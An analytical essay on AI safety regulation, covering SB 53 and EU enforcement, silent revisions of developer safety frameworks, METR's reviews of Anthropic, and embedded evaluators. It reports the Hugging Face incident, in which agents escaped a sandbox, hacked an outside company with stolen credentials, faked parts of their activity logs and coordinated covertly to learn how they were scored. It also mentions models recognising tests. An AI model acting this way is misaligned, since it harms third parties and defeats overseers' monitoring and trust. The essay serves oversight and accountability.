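Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both voluntary safety frameworks, had been public since 2023. Each company kept its existing framework and wrote a second one to comply with the new laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its equivalent in May 2026.

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and the public summary that OpenAI provides under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the four kinds of risk named in the Code: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the Code is probably why manipulation is back on the company's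 list.

OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for every risk except manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. A model at the second tier for loss of control can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

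The company also made new promises about procedure. It will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it will publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update to the framework. It names the American and Irish companies responsible for complying.

OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't say which tiers are unacceptable or which safeguards each tier requires. A reader who learned that a model was in the third tier couldn't tell whether OpenAI had to hold it back. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. A company worried about liability for broken promises would choose wording like this, though the science is also uncertain enough to justify some of it.

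Anthropic's compliance framework is harder to check. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed, but they can't compare the versions, as they could with an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework, but its account of the policy's revision didn't connect the two changes. The move may have strengthened those commitments, because SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow its compliance framework. But someone who read only the policy would think Anthropic had dropped them.

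Keeping two frameworks has a safety advantage because a company can try out ambitious ideas in the voluntary one without risking a penalty whenever it changes its mind. But California's attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary framework, unless the company also made a misleading statement about it.

The laws may have had a larger effect on Meta, which had published little about the risks of Llama 4 in 2025. Its 2026 safety framework contained 57 new commitments, more than any other revision Zhu examined, and the company also published a long report on the risks of Muse Spark. SB 53 probably contributed, since it requires large developers to publish both kinds of information. But Meta was also switching to a closed model, and it might have published more about risk anyway.

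### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

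In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed in this high-risk category, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It had said in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card that it needed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. But OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

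The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the company published it in the system card for the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. Clinical trials have a similar problem when researchers explain what their primary outcome meant after seeing the results. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the framework before it tested the model.

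SB 53 did little to help the Midas Project find the discrepancy, since OpenAI already published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily. But the law set a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the framework, so the company had to defend its conduct as lawful. Previously, it could have said that its plans had changed.

### Missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time on the basis of the compliance framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. In its system cards, OpenAI instead assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in that framework. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness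 Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks in the compliance framework.

The Midas Project's complaint about tiers seems weaker than its complaint about loss of control. OpenAI wrote in the compliance framework that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish "details" of its assessments, but it never explicitly promised to publish a tier for every model. It did write that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. If the system cards contain no such summary for loss of control, OpenAI either did the assessment and left it out, or didn't do it despite telling the public that it does.

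OpenAI might have good answers. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is one way people could lose control of a model. OpenAI may have published an assessment somewhere other than the system card, as its compliance framework allows. The models could also fall below California's compute threshold, though outsiders can't verify whether they do.

OpenAI made none of these arguments in the statements that Forlini quotes. It said it was "confident" that it had complied, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the compliance framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. These statements don't really answer the accusation, because OpenAI had designated the compliance framework as the one it follows under SB 53. But it had also written that the two frameworks together describe its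 practices, so a court might let it rely on both.

No authority appears to have brought a public enforcement case under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The attorney general's November complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company didn't follow its own internal policies, but the title page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state may still be able to use SB 53 in that case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

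The Midas Project is therefore in much the same position as the COMPare team, which found discrepancies in clinical trials that only journal editors could correct. The attorney general has more power than an editor, but outsiders can't tell whether he has rejected the allegations, is still investigating them or hasn't looked at them.

### How often companies announce changes

The Midas Project checked OpenAI's models against the company's safety frameworks. Louis Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how often developers change their safety frameworks without saying what they changed. His September 2026 study introduces the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

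Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. He broke each older version into individual commitments, looked for each one in the newer version, and also looked for new commitments. This gave him 710 commitments in total. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

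He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn about each change. A change was "announced" if they would learn what had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what had happened to it. Otherwise it was "silent". He calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

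lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes four material changes to its framework.

| Old version | New version | Changelog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will test models every three months | We will test models every six months | "We now test every six months" | Announced |
| Outside experts will review each model | Outside experts may review each model | "We updated our approach to outside review" | Partially announced |
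| We will stop a release if the model fails a test | We will consider stopping the release | No mention | Silent |
| No commitment | We will publish a yearly risk report | "We will publish a yearly risk report" | Announced |

The strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 50%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. A reader of this changelog would learn about the new report but not about the weaker rule on stopping a release.

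Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account from the developer. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. Zhu's main results were:

| Measure | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully announced (strict rate) | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Not mentioned at all (lenient rate) | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Existing commitments that became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere | 230 of 306 | 75% |
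| Strict rate for those changes | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strict rate for commitments that became stronger | 28 of 54 | 52% |

The first two rows and the last two cover only revisions with an account, while the middle row covers all 12.

Some of the changes matter a lot. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a model "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. In the next version it removed both the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates". It described the definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but the next version of its Preparedness Framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. None of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

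The 75% figure overstates how much the frameworks deteriorated because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If these also count as material changes, 48% of the changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. That is still a lot, but a framework can become stronger overall while many of its old commitments become weaker. Zhu also counted commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weaker. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

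The silent revision rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the text. In the example above, if the sentence about outside experts had been three commitments and the changelog had stayed the same, there would be six changes. The strict rate would rise to 67% and the lenient rate would fall to 17%, even though the developer had told readers the same amount. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the framework, his strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and his lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

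### Can AI coders be trusted?

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. He had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined 249 rows where any of the results disagreed with his own. He also gave those rows to new copies of Claude that couldn't see the earlier answers, and gave a sample of 50 rows to two other Claude models.

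The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On the announcement question, the two other models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's answers, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. In the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

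A bigger weakness is that no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently, and every AI coder was a Claude model. If Claude tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, the repeated checks could all contain the same mistake. Anthropic makes Claude, and its frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rate. There is no particular sign that Claude favoured Anthropic, but coding by other people or by another company's model would be a better check. Zhu published his data and coding instructions, so someone else could do this.

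The 64% is therefore a rough estimate. The finding that developers often omit important changes is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how one distinguishes announced from partially announced changes. Even the lenient rate is 30%, and Zhu published the old and new text for every change.

### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general statement such as "we made our safeguard requirements more flexible". Zhu proposes requiring developers either to list each material change and its direction or to publish a redline, a copy of the framework that marks every edit.

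Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The redlined revision that Zhu examined in full had five material changes, two of which Anthropic didn't fully announce outside the redline. But Anthropic didn't redline its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, which had 86 material changes. Its announcement didn't identify 58 of them on the strict measure, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

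Requiring developers to keep every old version online would be more useful than requiring only a redline. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with different text under the same web address or version number, and two of those replacements made material changes. A redline alone may not help much, since anyone with both versions can make one in seconds, and an important edit can be hard to spot among the trivial ones in a long redline.

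A list of changes would also be a specific claim by the company about its own policy. If the company left out a major weakening, the attorney general could accuse it of misleading the public. The list would take developers little work, since the staff who revise a framework presumably know most of what they are changing. They might argue about which changes are material, but SB 53 already requires them to decide that.

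The existing duty doesn't seem to have reduced silent revision. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions with an account before 2026 and 67% for the five after SB 53 took effect, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. In June 2026, xAI published a version of its framework with 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of them. If xAI published no justification, this case looks simpler for the attorney general than either of the Midas Project's allegations, because he wouldn't have to interpret a company's ambiguous promises.

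### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The sandbox could reach one internal service, which fetched software from public sources. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a computer with internet access.

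The agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its servers, partly by using stolen credentials. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without naming OpenAI. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and on August 26 it published a technical report. It also let METR and another research group investigate part of the incident. The public therefore learned about the attack from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. California law generally requires companies to tell people when hackers take their personal data, but KQED points out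 that AI developers have no similar duty to tell the public when a model escapes.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local.

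Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack could have qualified only under the law's provision on models that deceive their developer.

Snow's conclusion was reasonable but less obvious than it sounds. The law excludes deception during tests meant to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. After Snow gave the state's view, METR reported that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. Such deception counts only if it also materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. Even so, METR's findings meant there was stronger evidence for reporting the incident by the end of August than when Snow spoke.

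SB 53 didn't cover other incidents either, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener may therefore be right, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

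A broader reporting rule might not have informed the public, because developers submit incident reports through a confidential channel (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing trade secrets. Until the state publishes its first summary in 2027, the public can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

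### The European Commission's inquiries

In October, two months after the European Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. So far, the use of those powers has not produced public answers to all of the Commission's questions about these incidents.

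Both companies had already voluntarily given documents to the European Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss models escaping control.

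This is the clearest case so far of an AI law helping officials ask for more than a company had chosen to provide, but it isn't yet evidence that they received it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission hasn't published the replies, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies disclosed.

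A formal case could fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both companies' incidents, since they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also may not fully cover the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been on the market. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. But the attack also involved at least one unreleased model.

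If the exemption applies, the EU would have the same gap as California. Developers would have to assess and reduce the risks of models they sell, but regulators would have little power over an experiment that harmed someone before the model was released.

### Have developers changed what they do?

OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. According to Xinhua, it said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also told Boone that it had created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. These changes could make another escape less likely, but OpenAI had strong reasons to make them even without SB 53, because its models had attacked another company and the whole industry knew.

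OpenAI's position on regulation changed too. In August 2025, it had asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, it asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and to adopt stronger cybersecurity rules. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company cited the July incident as its reason. However, asking legislators for a rule takes little effort, and OpenAI could already monitor its own training without a new law.

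Zhu's figures don't suggest that the laws made conduct much worse by leading developers to weaken promises they could be punished for breaking. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved one, compared with 72% afterwards. Developers were already loosening their frameworks before California could penalise them, so competition or second thoughts about the original promises may explain the changes better than SB 53 does.

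Some effects would be hard to see from outside. For example, a safety team might have persuaded its managers to run an extra test because the company's framework was now legally binding, and nobody would announce a violation that this prevented. To detect such effects, researchers would need to compare developers covered by SB 53 with similar ones it doesn't cover, as they did with mines whose owners reported to the SEC. That will be difficult, because so few companies train frontier models and the largest sell in both California and the EU.

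## What would let outsiders check a developer's claims

Outsiders sometimes can't check a company's published safety claim, even one made in good faith, because its wording is too vague. For example, OpenAI promised to keep risk at "acceptable" levels, but no test result could prove it had broken that promise.

A numerical claim can also be hard to check if the developer doesn't explain its methods. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) in 100. A developer could truthfully report that the model failed the task or that the model solved it, depending on how many attempts were allowed.

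*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format. When a developer and an outside group both reported results for the same test, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. The figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety tests.

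Outsiders can run their own tests if they have access to the model, but with a closed model they normally get only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, and they can't use internal models at all. They may also be unable to repeat the developer's own test, because developers eventually withdraw old models and keep some questions secret so that models can't learn the answers. Independent results are therefore rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

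### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm.

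METR reviewed the argument using the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

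A careful reader of the public report could have worked some of this out. Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the public report also covers a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the safeguards had gaps, but that the models weren't yet capable enough for those gaps to lead to a catastrophe.

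But that reader couldn't have known that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse. METR told the public this in its review, but not how much worse. The review also didn't let anyone confirm that Anthropic had its facts right, because METR worked only from the company's report. METR could find weak arguments, but it couldn't check the company's account of its monitoring against the underlying records.

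METR's main reason for agreeing, that the model was too weak in July to cause a catastrophe, may also soon stop applying. Anthropic may have a more capable successor by the winter, and it would then have to rely more on the safeguards that METR doubted.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. That is reassuring about this review, but the public can't tell whether a company with a veto has blocked a harsher review.

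METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have hidden these problems with the report's evidence.

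### More access, but less published evidence

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader could just as easily have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was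 low but says the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Outsiders can't redo this judgement because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

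Readers got METR's whole review in October, though METR had seen only a company report. It had seen far more in November but could publish much less of what had persuaded it.

Giving outsiders access can be useful even if they never see the evidence, because preparing for their check can lead a developer to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR and before the outside check had started, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

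METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack uncovered facts that outsiders couldn't have inferred from the damage. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely wouldn't remove an agent's reason to look for the scoring rules.

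### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow evaluators to do

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's approach, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, announces a pilot with four groups.

| Term | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its four evaluators |
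|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed subject for each group |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently, with limits on what they can use from staff interviews |
| Financial independence | Evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially | Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods |

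OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. METR published its November assessment of Anthropic a week after its access ended, so Anthropic's checks didn't delay it for long. That assessment began before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. Future reports will show whether the "narrow" redactions are narrower than that. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish.

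NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

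Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a serious restriction, since employees exposed more corporate frauds than auditors or regulators in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers will then know, like the buyers in Milgrom's model, that the company is withholding information, and can be suspicious of its silence.

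Apollo has already needed its right to discuss limits on its access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying training, tests and internal use. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement, but if Apollo reports finding no subversion, they will know to ask how much it could examine.

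Financial ties can also make an evaluator less independent. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit.

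Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which seems the more serious problem. Anthropic compares the evaluators in its offices to bank examiners, but unlike a bank, it can ask them to leave.

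### The case for publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She says outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses about the danger and look for evidence.

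She gives three reasons for publishing that evidence. Companies could learn what works at their competitors, which is hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate. And readers could judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust every scientific judgement. METR's report on Hugging Face partly met that standard. It explained its methods in an appendix but omitted the prompts and code, so another group could follow the reasoning but not rerun the analysis exactly.

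Cotra's experience with METR's study of four developers suggests that companies' control over questions limits what evaluators learn. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she explains that METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment. It couldn't ask companies to "describe your training process in detail" and follow up on whatever looked strange. Only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers until the companies had finished redacting them, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could join the discussion.

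The strongest objection is that the evidence can help competitors. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is plausible for a study of what speeds up AI research. Cotra's first benefit also depends on competitors learning from what evaluators publish, and they will learn about more than safety. She concedes that complete research transparency would destroy very valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

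The trade-secret argument is weaker for the monitoring failures that METR saw in the August report, because a competitor gains little from learning that Anthropic's monitors missed something. Security is a better reason to withhold such examples, since a malicious user might copy them, but it usually stops applying once the company has fixed the problem. Developers could set a date for publishing the details, as software companies do with vulnerabilities. If evidence has to stay secret longer, they could list what they withheld and why, as METR's table does, so that readers at least know where they are relying on someone else's judgement.

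### How far trials and company accounts are a guide

| Feature | Drug trials | Listed companies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unit | One treatment at a stated dose | One company over a quarter or year | A model that its developer may retrain or give new tools at any time |
| Standard measure | Deaths, heart attacks, symptom scales | Revenue and profit under accounting rules | Mostly tests that the developer chooses |
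| Date stamp | Registration before the first patient enrols | Filing deadlines | A report at release, but no public record of planned tests |
| Audit | Regulators can inspect records | An independent accounting firm, required by law | Evaluators whom the developer invites |
| Skilled readers | Regulators, academics, doctors | Investors and analysts | A few non-profits and researchers |
| Sanction | Refusal to approve the drug or publish the trial, and occasionally fines | Lawsuits, fines, a lower share price | Fines under new laws, so far untested |

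Neither system fits AI perfectly. A drug remains the same molecule throughout a trial, but a developer can change a model within a week, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next. Company accounts handle change better because they cover a whole organisation over a period. In its June progress report, METR (2026) similarly calls periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at release. Regular company-wide reports would suit questions such as how well monitoring works, while something like trial registration would suit individual tests.

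Standard measures will be harder to copy. Nissen and Wolski could combine trials of rosiglitazone because the trials all counted heart attacks, but researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a model's tendency to undermine human control. A regulator that chose one benchmark now might choose badly, and developers could train their models to score well on it. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks mean anything more than that models were trained to score well on them.

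A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers did something similar when it temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet around the end of a quarter, knowing that investors would see the figures. Average debt over the quarter would have been much harder to manipulate. Similarly, records of ordinary use are harder for a model to distort than test results, though it could still behave better if it detects signs of monitoring.

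Auditors are imperfect checks because they take fees from the companies they audit. But the law requires a listed company to have an auditor, so it can't avoid scrutiny by cancelling the contract. Evaluators also need more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

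A date stamp looks like the easiest feature to adopt, because it doesn't require experts to agree on the best test. Each developer could choose its own measure, as long as it recorded the choice before seeing the result.

### A register entry for one safety test

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model rarely breaks out of a sandbox when it can't finish its task inside. It could file an entry like this in a public register.

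| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date registered | March 1, 2027 |
| Model version | "Model A", identified by a cryptographic hash of its weights, with its instructions and tools listed |
| Measure | Number of attempts in which the model connects to any computer outside the sandbox, according to the network's logs |
| Number of attempts | 300, one on each of 300 tasks, with a limit of two hours per attempt |
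| Threshold | The model passes only if it makes no outside connection |
| Test dates | March 3–10 |
| Reporting deadline | March 31, or before release or wider internal use if that comes first |

The developer could give the tasks to an evaluator and publish only a hash of the file, so the evaluator could later confirm that nobody had replaced them. This would protect trade secrets and dangerous material. The deadline for reporting results has to be short, because a model could be obsolete before a one-year limit like the one for American drug trials ran out.

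The number of attempts and the threshold determine what a pass means. A model that broke out in 1% of attempts would have only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 attempts without a breakout. Passing that test is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate on similar tasks is below 1%. It's much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a model that broke out in 0.5% of attempts would pass 22% of the time and would break out about 5,000 times across a million similar tasks.

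| What happens after registration | Would the register expose it? |
|---|---|
| The model breaks out twice, and the developer raises the limit to three | Yes |
| The developer decides to count only connections to the public internet | Yes |
| The developer stops after 200 clean attempts and reports a pass | Yes, if it reports the number |
| The developer never reports the result | Yes, once the deadline passes |
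| The developer trains the model further, then releases it | Only if it must also publish a hash of the released version |
| The developer runs the whole test repeatedly and reports only a clean run | No |
| The developer trains the model on the test's tasks | No |
| The model recognises the test and stays in the sandbox | No |

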